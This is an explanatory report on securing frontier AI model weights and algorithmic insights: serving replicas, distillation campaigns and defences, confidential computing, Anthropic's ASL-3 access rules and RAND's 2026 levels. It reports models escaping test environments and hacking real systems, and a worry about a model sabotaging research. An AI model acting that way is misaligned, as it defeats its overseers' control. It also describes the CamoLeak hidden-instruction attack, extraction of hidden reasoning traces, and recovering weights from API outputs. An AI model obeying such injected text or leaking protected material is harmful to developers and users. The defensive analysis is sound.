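Other parts of the outline would not suit a frontier developer well. It assumes that AI systems have a moderate impact under FIPS 199, although NIST intends to revisit this. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the high-impact controls. The outline also assumes that data theft may do less harm during development and training than after deployment. This is plausible for its two examples, software that predicts equipment failures and software that screens job applicants, but it doesn't fit a frontier developer's unreleased models. NIST therefore shouldn't carry this assumption over to the overlay for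 developers.

The outline links its controls to attacks in NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. NIST (2026) released a new draft of the taxonomy on November 9, now focused on attacks on AI agents, and will take comments until December 18. The overlays will probably need new links before NIST can finish them.

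## Serving models to the public: distillation campaigns and copies in the cloud

After a model reaches the release registry, the serving systems load it onto as many machines as customer demand requires. This stage puts the weights in more places at once than any other, and it is the only one where strangers can send text to the machines that hold them.

### The path of a request

When a customer's program asks a model to summarize a contract, the gateway decrypts the request, checks the customer's access key and usage limits, and may have a small model screen the text for misuse. A router then chooses a replica, a group of accelerators (AI chips) that together hold a complete copy of the model.

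On the replica's server, an ordinary processor turns the text into tokens and passes them to the accelerators, which first process the whole contract and cache the intermediate results. The accelerators then generate the summary one token at a time, reading weights from their memory for every token. The summary returns through any output filters to the gateway, which encrypts it for the customer.

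| Place | Does it hold weights? | Can a program there read them? |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway and router | No | No |
| Release registry | Yes, on disk | Only with the decryption key |
| Server's own disk | Often, for quick restarts | Only with the key, if the developer encrypts this copy too |
| Server's main memory | While the model loads | Yes |
| Accelerator memory | As long as the replica runs | Yes, on an ordinary machine |

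An intruder who controls the gateway can read customers' prompts but won't find any weights there, while one with administrator rights on a replica's server may be able to get both.

### A thousand replicas

The number of copies depends on demand. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to one byte each, takes up 1 TB. A server with eight accelerators of 192 GB each has about 1.5 TB of accelerator memory, enough for one replica and its caches. If a replica produces 2,000 tokens per second across all its customers, and demand peaks at 2 million tokens per second, the developer needs 1,000 replicas. Each of these servers holds a complete working copy of the model, split evenly across its eight accelerators.

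The developer might spread the replicas over ten regions to keep them close to customers:

| Who runs the data centers | Regions | Replicas |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 2 | 400 |
| Cloud partner A | 5 | 350 |
| Cloud partner B | 3 | 250 |

If every server also keeps a copy on its own disk and every region has one in storage, the total is 2,010 copies of one version of one model.

In the inventory, one row for each combination of operator, region and software version makes more sense than 2,010 rows, because most of the servers are identical. A flaw in the serving software could expose all 1,000 replicas, and partner A's administrators may be able to reach all 350 of theirs. Adding 100 replicas at partner A changes the risk very little, but the first replica at a new partner brings in new administrators, buildings and repair staff.

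### What a thief can take

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner calls the models themselves the crown jewels of frontier AI companies. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. An attacker needs the weight file to steal a model.

Someone who can only send requests to a model can't get the file containing its weights. They may be able to calculate a small part of the weights from the model's answers, or train another model to imitate it.

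LLMjacking, the use of stolen access keys, doesn't expose the weights either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a set of 2026 intrusions in which criminals stole companies' AI access keys from the companies' software vendors and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

### Calculating weights from answers

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed that ordinary requests could reveal some of a commercial model's weights. A language model's last step turns *h* internal numbers, which represent the text so far, into a score for each of the *V* tokens that could come next. If *x* is the list of internal numbers and *W* is a matrix of weights with *V* rows and *h* columns, the scores are:

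*z* = *Wx*

*V* might be 100,000 while *h* is only a few thousand. Whatever prompt the attacker sends, the scores are a combination of the same *h* columns of *W*. The attacker collects more than *h* lists of scores and uses singular value decomposition to count the independent directions in them, which gives *h*, the width of the model. The directions also reveal *W*, apart from an unknown *h*-by-*h* transformation.

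The companies' interfaces returned the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but they also let customers raise the score of any token. The researchers could raise different tokens in each request to bring every token into the visible list, then subtract the amount they had added. They recovered the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also measured the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000.

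OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. An effective defense is to stop customers from boosting tokens and getting exact probabilities in the same query. Even without a defense, the attack recovers only the last layer. In a trillion-weight model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a width of 16,384, that layer's matrix would contain about 3.3 billion weights, or 0.33% of the total. The attack also reveals the model's width, which is a minor algorithmic insight.

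### Imitating a model by training on its answers

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher." Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Toner explains that people now often use the word for any method of generating training data with another company's model. The most valuable outputs are reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, because they include the steps that lead to the answer.

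OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all disclosed distillation by Chinese companies in early 2026, and Anthropic gave the most detail. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access through large numbers of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) counted about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. The accounts were spread across Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms, so no single company could see the whole campaign.

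In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven companies. It gave volumes for five of them.

| Company | Disclosed | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million | Not given |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
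| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one proxy network |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during a ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that the accusation covered 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two counts can't be added together.

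The exchanges also had different purposes. Alibaba used a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags, then trained its Qwen models on the result. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude to produce training data. A high number of exchanges therefore doesn't necessarily mean a lot of new training material.

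According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as the work of its own Kimi model. It also found a way around Anthropic's protection for reasoning traces. Claude returned a coded reference instead of the full reasoning, so that a later request in the same conversation could continue from it. Moonshot saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. DeepSeek used the same method.

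The forwarding also exposed another asset, the data of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers. One DeepSeek user's requests contained working credentials for a Russian government database, and those credentials ended up with Anthropic, an American company. A DeepSeek customer mapping where its data goes would not have listed Anthropic.

The other two companies in the September report, SenseTime and MiniMax, could collect conversations without sending the requests themselves. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect customers' exchanges with American models.

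### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and MiniMax's product schedule. That is a reasonable basis, but outsiders can't examine the underlying records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

The US government has since backed the accusations. A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and lists GPT, Gemini and Grok models among the targets as well as Claude.

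Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with model release dates and with Anthropic's own report. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but mid-2025 would still be too early. They also accuse Moonshot of taking significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report of the same month mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and that case appears to involve Zhipu.

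Moonshot employee Randy Xian had already mocked the Fable accusation in July, after a White House adviser made it. Shen (2026) quotes his reply in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*: Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. This is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, but it doesn't rule out a short final round of training on them. Shen also reports that several AI experts object that a model's output isn't copyrighted. Toner describes the conduct the three American companies complain about as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual matter.

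Xian was speaking as an individual. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on the June accusation. China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the ministry's spokesperson as arguing that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use. This argument is true of distillation in general, but it doesn't answer the claims about fraudulent accounts.

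### How much distillation helps the copier

Toner told the Senate in April that distillation can't be used to steal a model wholesale. A developer can use it to speed up or skip some phases of training, but still needs its own chips, engineers and other training methods. Toner thought it unlikely that distillation was the main reason Chinese companies kept up with American ones, and said that public information didn't show how much it contributed.

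The three agencies concluded the opposite, calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They inferred this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. But scale shows how much effort the companies put in, and it is weak evidence of what they gained, since a company might send millions of requests because access is cheap.

Experiments provide better evidence. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could significantly improve a student model's coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports another of the company's tests. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 percent. The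 full reasoning was more useful than the summaries, but calculating the total benefit of distillation would also require the student's score beforehand.

None of this shows how much of Kimi's or Qwen's abilities came from Claude. Toner's position still seems right, although the campaigns disclosed since April are much larger than those known at the time.

Distillation matters for an asset inventory because a developer can keep every copy of its weights secure and still lose part of its lead. Anthropic warns that its protections against misuse don't transfer to a student model along with the copied abilities.

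### Defenses against distillation

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. 许 describes three layers:

- **Protected reasoning.** Accounts created after August 31 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation with the newest models, which attackers used to do to make Claude reveal its reasoning.
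- **Classifiers.** They block attempts to extract reasoning, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent.
- **Costs.** Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and have to pay for blocked requests.

OpenAI has also tried to block distillation by reducing leaks of its models' reasoning traces. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in the company's internal tests, attacks meant to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

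These figures measure how much data gets out, not how good the copy is. A campaign as large as Alibaba's could lose 90 percent of its data and still have the equivalent of 15 million exchanges, almost as many as Anthropic counted for all three companies in February. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious problem in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers usually test a defense right after distillation, but a real copier would then train the student further with reinforcement learning. Some defenses that had looked effective no longer worked after this extra training. Data that was easy to get from existing interfaces improved the student's reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. Javaheri and colleagues think defenses that look at whole batches of requests could work better.

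Restricting access to a model is a more drastic defense. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public, but a developer can't restrict a model it wants to sell widely. When Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's hacking abilities, it turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. A developer therefore has to protect its older models too, and it depends partly on its competitors' defenses.

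Defenses against distillation can also harm honest customers. O'Shei objects that people who run AI agents need to see the reasoning, since it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. The three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. If the suspicion is mistaken, a paying customer gets worse answers and doesn't know why. Blocking the request would at least make the mistake visible. Anthropic has given up revenue by turning away distillers who paid for trillions of tokens, according to 许, so a developer has a financial reason not to search thoroughly for them.

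### Confidential computing for inference

Distillation defenses do nothing for the 1,000 working copies. Confidential computing can shield those from the rest of the machine, including the cloud provider's administrators. Loading a model then works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends them to the cloud partner and keeps the key on its own key server.
2. When a serving machine starts, its processor computes hashes of the firmware and software it has loaded.
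3. The processor signs the hashes, together with a random number from the key server, using a secret key built into the hardware. The accelerator produces a similar signed report. This step is called attestation.
4. The key server checks that the signatures trace back to the manufacturers, that the random number is the one it just sent, and that the hashes match software the developer has approved.
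5. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key in a form that only this protected environment can open. The machine decrypts the weights there and passes them to the accelerators over an encrypted link.

The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report from a machine that was once secure. If an administrator changes the serving program to save the weights to disk, the program's hash changes and the machine doesn't get the key.

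*Confidential Inference Systems*, a June 2025 design paper from Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes how to protect both customers' prompts and a developer's weights in this way. It covers accelerators with and without built-in confidential computing. For those without it, a protected environment on the CPU has to control what reaches the accelerator. This approach works on more kinds of chips, but the accelerator can't prove its own state, so the developer has to trust more of the surrounding machine.

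Nvidia first built confidential computing into an accelerator with the H100. The weights remain unencrypted in the H100's memory, but the hardware blocks the server from reading them. The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts the links between accelerators, which matters when a model is spread over eight of them.

In a 2024 benchmark of the H100, Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that confidential computing slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7 percent, and large models hardly at all, because most of the delay came from moving data between the processor and the accelerator. At 7 percent, the developer in the example would need about 75 extra replicas to serve the same demand. The benchmark used models far smaller than a trillion weights, so the slowdown for a frontier model could differ. Engineers also lose some of their usual ways to investigate faults, since a tool that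 can inspect a replica's memory could also copy the weights.

Physical access is a harder problem. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that places a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines and could then forge attestation reports, including for setups with Nvidia accelerators. A dishonest technician at a cloud partner could use a forged report to obtain the decryption key for the weights. The developer can reduce this risk by having the key server also check that the request comes from a known machine in a guarded building, but the developer then depends again on the partner's guards and records.

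Attestation shows which program is running but doesn't establish that the program is safe. If the approved serving software has a flaw that lets a customer read memory, all 1,000 replicas will have that flaw and still pass the check. The key server also becomes a meta-asset, because an intruder who can add a hash to its list of approved software can have the weights decrypted on a machine of their choice. Changes to that list should therefore require two-party authorization.

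## Anthropic's rules on who may reach model weights

Attestation controls which machines can decrypt the weights, but a developer also has to decide which of its employees can reach them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures the company introduced in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. Some make the model harder to misuse through its public interface. The rest, called the ASL-3 Security Standard, protect one asset, the model's weights.

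Anthropic wrote the standard for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its filters block many requests for this kind of help, but a thief could run a stolen copy without the filters and ask as many questions as they liked. Anthropic activated the standard for Opus 4 as a precaution. It hadn't established that the model was this dangerous, but it could no longer rule it out.

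### What the standard requires

| Question | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|
| Who may have access? | Employees whose role requires it |
| What must they provide? | A physical security key and a reason |
| Who approves? | A second party, at the time of the request |
| How long does access last? | A limited period, after which it ends automatically |
| What do the logs cover? | Security events, collected centrally, with automatic alerts for suspicious activity |
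| Which software may run? | On staff devices, only approved programs |

Anthropic doesn't say how long the period is or who can be the second party. The measures are among more than 100 new controls, which include early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. In May 2025, Anthropic was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls, so the rules didn't yet apply everywhere.

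The list of approved programs protects employees' laptops, not the servers that hold the weights. It wouldn't stop an engineer from hiding a few lines in the training program that copy each checkpoint somewhere else. Anthropic relies on code checks to guard against that. Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews, a designated team owns the most critical parts, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically. Claude helps review routine changes so that the extra checks don't slow engineers down too much.

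### Two-party authorization, step by step

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, a post from July 2023, already mentioned that the company was introducing two-party controls. Suppose an engineer has to open a checkpoint to find out why a model produces garbled text. In a system like Anthropic's, the request could go as follows:

1. The engineer logs in with a physical security key, so a stolen password isn't enough.
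2. The engineer names the checkpoint and explains why the task requires it.
3. A second person checks that the engineer really is working on this problem and can't solve it without the weights.
4. If the second person approves, the approval tool issues a temporary credential for that checkpoint only.
5. The storage system checks the credential and logs what the engineer reads.
6. The credential expires, and the engineer has to ask again for more time.

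The time limit reduces the hours in which an attacker can use a stolen account to reach the weights. If the engineer needs the weights for six hours a week, the account has access for six hours instead of all 168.

The second person protects against one bribed or hacked employee, but how much protection they add depends heavily on who can approve requests. Suppose 50 employees work with the weights, and each has an independent 1 percent chance per year of taking a bribe or losing control of their account. If any of them can act alone, an attacker has about a 40 percent chance of finding a way in. If any of the 50 can approve a colleague's request, the attacker needs two of them, and the chance falls to 9 percent. If only four people outside the group can approve requests, the attacker needs one of the 50 and one of the four, and the chance falls to 1.6 percent.

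The calculation assumes that people fail independently, which isn't true of two people who agree to sell a model together. A developer can make collusion harder by having software pick the approver at random, so that an engineer requesting access can't arrange for an accomplice to review the request.

Approval can also become routine. If 50 engineers each make three requests a week, four approvers will handle almost 1,900 requests each in a 50-week year. Nearly all the requests will be legitimate, so an approver may stop reading the reasons. The developer could occasionally send fake requests with bad reasons and count how many the approvers reject.

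An intruder who controls the approval tool may not need to fool anyone, because the tool can issue a credential without a second person's approval. That makes the tool a meta-asset. One remedy is for both people to sign the request with their own security keys and for the storage system to check both signatures itself.

Two-party authorization also does little against malware that waits on the engineer's computer until a genuine request is approved, because both people have acted honestly and the credential is valid. The developer then depends on other controls, such as the limit on outgoing data.

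### Which attackers the standard covers

The standard covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and some of Anthropic's own employees. It also covers state-sponsored hackers who attack many targets with known techniques. It excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic. It also excludes around ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks using flaws nobody else knows about.

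Whether the standard covers an employee depends on their access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic classes employees without access as "basic" insider risks, which the standard covers. It classes those who have permanent access or can request temporary access as "sophisticated" insider risks, which the standard excludes. A skilled hacker in the sales department who has no access would therefore be a basic risk, while a junior engineer who can request temporary access would be a sophisticated one.

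Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves out some of the people who could most easily take the weights. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

### The dispute over insiders

Until May 2025, the exclusion in Anthropic's policy explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) widened it to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The new version took effect on May 14, eight days before Anthropic activated the standard.

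The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons. For weapons, the company worried mainly about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of wording prompts that reliably gets around the safeguards, than through theft. It also thought the few employees capable of stealing a model didn't change the risk much. The standard also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. For these, Anthropic worried that the model might sabotage the company's work from inside, which doesn't require theft.

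Critics doubted that the group was small. Anthropic hadn't defined "systems that process model weights" or published how many employees could access them. If the group included everyone who worked with a model other than through a restricted interface, it might cover much of the technical staff. Critics also pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that can't stop its engineers from stealing the weights may struggle to stop a criminal who is logged in as one of them.

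One thief can supply many users, as in the LLaMA leak, which weakens Anthropic's argument about weapons. Its argument about AI research also doesn't account for a rival that steals a model to speed up its own work. But the controls that affect a group still apply when the standard excludes that group. For example, engineers with access to the weights still need a second person's approval.

The timing led critics to suspect that Anthropic changed the standard because it couldn't meet it. That is possible, but the dates alone don't prove it. Anthropic may instead have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. An outside audit of its compliance before May 14 could have settled the question.

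### Using a model and reading its weights

Between using a model and reading its weights there are other kinds of access, which many researchers need.

| Access | What the person can do | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Send text and get answers | Writing code, most evaluations |
| Inspection | See and change the model's internal calculations | Interpretability |
| Training | Change the weights through a training program | Fine-tuning experiments |
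| Reading | Open or copy the weights file | Repairing checkpoints, converting formats |

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior from what happens inside it. A researcher might run thousands of honest and dishonest answers through a model and record its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. If one pattern appears mainly with the dishonest answers, the researcher can suppress it and see whether the model becomes more honest. An interface that returns only text lets the researcher run the answers through the model, but not record or change its activations.

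Anthropic (2026) reports in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of security and safety goals, that all its recent system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) include evidence from interpretability. The company can't simply ban access to model weights for interpretability work, because it needs that access to check whether its models are safe.

But inspecting a model can reveal almost as much as reading its weights. Much of a layer's computation is multiplying its input by a matrix of weights. If the layer takes in 16,384 numbers, someone who records its inputs and outputs for 16,384 suitably different cases can solve for the whole matrix without opening the weight file. Doing this for every layer would reveal most of the model.

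The recordings are also very large. At two bytes per number, one such layer's activations take up about 33 KB per token, or 33 TB per billion tokens. That is more than 16 times the size of a trillion-parameter model's weights, so if the recordings were copied elsewhere, a thief could hide a stolen model in the traffic. It makes more sense to keep the recordings next to the model, let researchers analyze them there, and allow only charts and short summaries to leave.

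### How many people have access, and what it costs

Anthropic has published some staff figures, but they don't show how many people can reach the weights. In May 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, just above the 5 percent minimum it expected the standard to require. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to share unredacted versions of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, with all staff who have regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. It said the company was growing and some of the information needed more compartmentalization.

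It is also unclear how much these rules slow research. Two-party authorization alone would take roughly 17.5 hours a week, or about half of one person's working time, if the 50 engineers in the earlier example wait five minutes for each of their combined 150 weekly requests and an approver spends two minutes on each. That is a small loss for a frontier developer. The company could lose much more time if engineers have to wait for an approver who is asleep or stop an experiment when a credential expires.

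Stricter isolation is likely to reduce productivity further. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan to build a small-scale research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks and a few limited remote connections, and to measure how much it slowed people down. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes and was running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, but its update gave no figure for that loss. It planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. This fits RAND's view that isolation is much easier for serving a model than for research.

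### What became of ASL-3

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. The old version specified which safety and security measures each level of capability required, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. It still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but the details may change. It will report noteworthy changes in its Risk Reports.

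The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that developers have security roughly at RAND's SL4. They should also be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, would gain little extra ability to cause a catastrophe. This brings the insiders that ASL-3 left out back into scope. However, Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations on its own.

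According to the roadmap, Anthropic aims by January 1, 2027, to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people or models. There is reason to include models, since Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments over the summer, and that some hacked into real systems.

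To protect integrity, Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, which would help expose an intruder who had secretly altered or replaced the model. While building it, the company began signing all the text its models exchange internally, and it has already found one rare, harmless error through these signatures.

### The pretraining delay

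Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026, that its next model's pretraining would start at least six weeks late, in January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's recent decisions as first steps toward the rules he wants governments to adopt. The passage on the delay, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), gives better alignment and the security of the weights as main reasons. Amodei says that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard before training the next generation of models.

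Johnson describes the delay as a pause in the model's release, but Anthropic paused releases separately, to improve its filters against misuse. Johnson also quotes Amodei as saying the company had limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. This limit applies to using the model, and an employee can get around it only by getting access to the weights or someone else's account.

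One of Anthropic's security projects is to replace other companies' software with its own code, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. This would leave fewer suppliers through which an attacker could reach the weights. It could also introduce new flaws, since more people have usually looked for mistakes in widely used software.

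Six weeks won't be enough for all the security improvements Anthropic has planned. Its roadmap sets July 1, 2027, as the target for most of them, about six months after pretraining is due to start. Amodei has said the company could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

According to Deutscher, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote on the same day that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits Anthropic's original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks. These frameworks may still have different access rules.

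OpenAI described rules close to Anthropic's in a June 2024 post about the security of its research systems. Several people had to approve access to storage that held sensitive weights, and permissions expired unless someone renewed them.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 defined security levels for future models. At one of the middle levels, employees outside the core research team couldn't access weights on their own unless they had a business need. At the next level, even trusted developers had to be in a data center or another trusted workplace to access weights on their own. A 2025 revision replaced these descriptions with references to RAND's security levels.

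The middle level exempted the core research team, which probably overlaps heavily with the employees Anthropic left out of ASL-3. Both companies found it hardest to restrict the people who work most closely with the models. OpenAI's written rule had no such exemption, but its text doesn't show how often approvers refuse a request or how many exceptions exist. Deutscher reports that Amodei wants auditors to simulate attacks on AI companies to test how well they protect their weights. If the auditors started some of those attacks from an ordinary researcher's account, they could measure how well the rules work against insiders.

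## RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights

Rules about who may read the weights don't protect a technique that an engineer can remember. In a July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore wrote separate security levels for algorithmic insights. Their definition covers a new idea and the code that implements it, as long as the idea materially improves an AI system. It excludes weights, raw datasets and methods that are already public, unless a company has built those methods into something proprietary.

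The report sorts insights into three categories.

| Category | Examples | What a thief needs to use them |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and training | Architectures, ways of filtering data, rules for dividing a budget between model size and data | Usually a large cluster |
| Post-training | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, cheap fine-tuning methods | A pretrained model, which can be a public one |
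| Inference and deployment | Compression, software that lets a model use tools | A trained model and a few servers |

From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a method that halves the computing power needed for training would give a rival eight months of average progress, and one that cuts it by 10 percent would give about five weeks. If progress is faster now, both gains are shorter.

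### What makes an insight easy to steal

RAND uses four properties to judge how exposed an insight is: its size, how many people need access to it, the medium it exists in, and whether outsiders can observe it. Two more, transferability and shelf life, affect how much a thief would want it. The table applies all six to two invented examples, a one-sentence trick (such as "use more code in the last tenth of pretraining") and a training codebase of 50,000 lines.

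| Property | One-sentence trick | Training codebase |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A few words | About 2 MB |
| Access | A few researchers who choose the data | Most engineers who work on training |
| Medium | Memory, chat messages, a line in a settings file | Repositories, laptops, build servers |
| Observability | Very low, since the finished model may show no sign of it | Low, though prices and speed hint at its efficiency |
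| Transferability | High, because it may work on many language models | Lower, because a rival with different chips has to rewrite parts |
| Shelf life | Perhaps months, until someone else tries it | Longer as a whole, though individual parts date quickly |

An algorithmic insight is probably harder to protect than a codebase, even though fewer people know it, because a researcher can reveal it in conversation, while a thief has to get the codebase out of the company.

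Even the codebase is tiny compared with a model. To make weights harder to steal, RAND's 2024 report would let each researcher take out only 1 GB of data a month, but that is enough for 500 copies of the codebase. A developer therefore can't protect code by limiting how much data leaves.

### Source code as an asset

Engineers often keep a copy of the code on their own machines to change and test it every day. Each copy usually includes the repository's history, so a secret method deleted last year may still be in it. The history can also contain passwords and access keys. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat a figure from RAND's 2024 report that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes saved on GitHub, a code-hosting service, contained unprotected secrets of this kind. At that rate, a repository with 100,000 changes would have about 550 that contain such secrets, though a careful company should do better.

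AI coding assistants can also expose restricted methods. An assistant with access to the whole codebase may suggest such a method to an engineer who isn't allowed to open the file it came from. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called CamoLeak, which used hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak source code and keys from private repositories. An assistant should therefore have no more access than the person using it.

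One of RAND's measures keeps the sensitive parts of a program separate until a job needs them. For example, only six researchers might be able to open the repository that holds a secret optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. When another engineer starts a training run, the build system adds the optimizer to the main code, then removes the assembled program when the run ends, so the engineer can use the optimizer without reading it. However, if the run crashes inside the optimizer, the engineer has to wait for one of the six to look into it.

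RAND's report deals almost entirely with theft, but code also needs protection from hidden changes. Someone who adds a few lines to the training program could sabotage every model it trains. Harmful code can also arrive in outside software, as in 2024, when attackers compromised XZ Utils, an open-source compression library. At RAND's third level, developers review outside software and lock the exact version they use. To guard against harmful changes by employees, a developer needs something like Anthropic's signed changes and extra reviews.

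### How RAND rated the attacks

The ratings come mainly from a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and another ten contributed remotely. RAND also interviewed eight experts individually.

The experts gave yes-or-no judgments on whether each attack was feasible and whether a defender could mitigate it. RAND combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. It then calculated "gap scores," which compare what attackers can do with how well the proposed defenses would stop them. For example, if attackers scored 4 and the defenses scored 2, that security level needed more measures.

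A score made from yes-or-no answers partly measures agreement among the experts. If all 20 thought an attack was just barely feasible, it would presumably get a 5. Readers also can't easily check the results, because the report refers them for the full scores to Appendix D, which covers compartments instead.

The choice of experts matters too. RAND lists eight under security engineering or security leadership, three under human intelligence (spying through people), and only one under AI research. Such a group is well placed to judge break-ins and recruitment by spies, but less so to judge how soon rivals will discover a training method or how much isolation would slow research. RAND later sought comments from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which may have helped.

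The report lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as the 2024 report. RAND counts 38 as inherited and six as new.

| Category | Vectors in 2024 | Vectors in 2026 | New vectors for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | 3 | None |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | 3 | None |
| Undermining access control | 4 | 2 | None |
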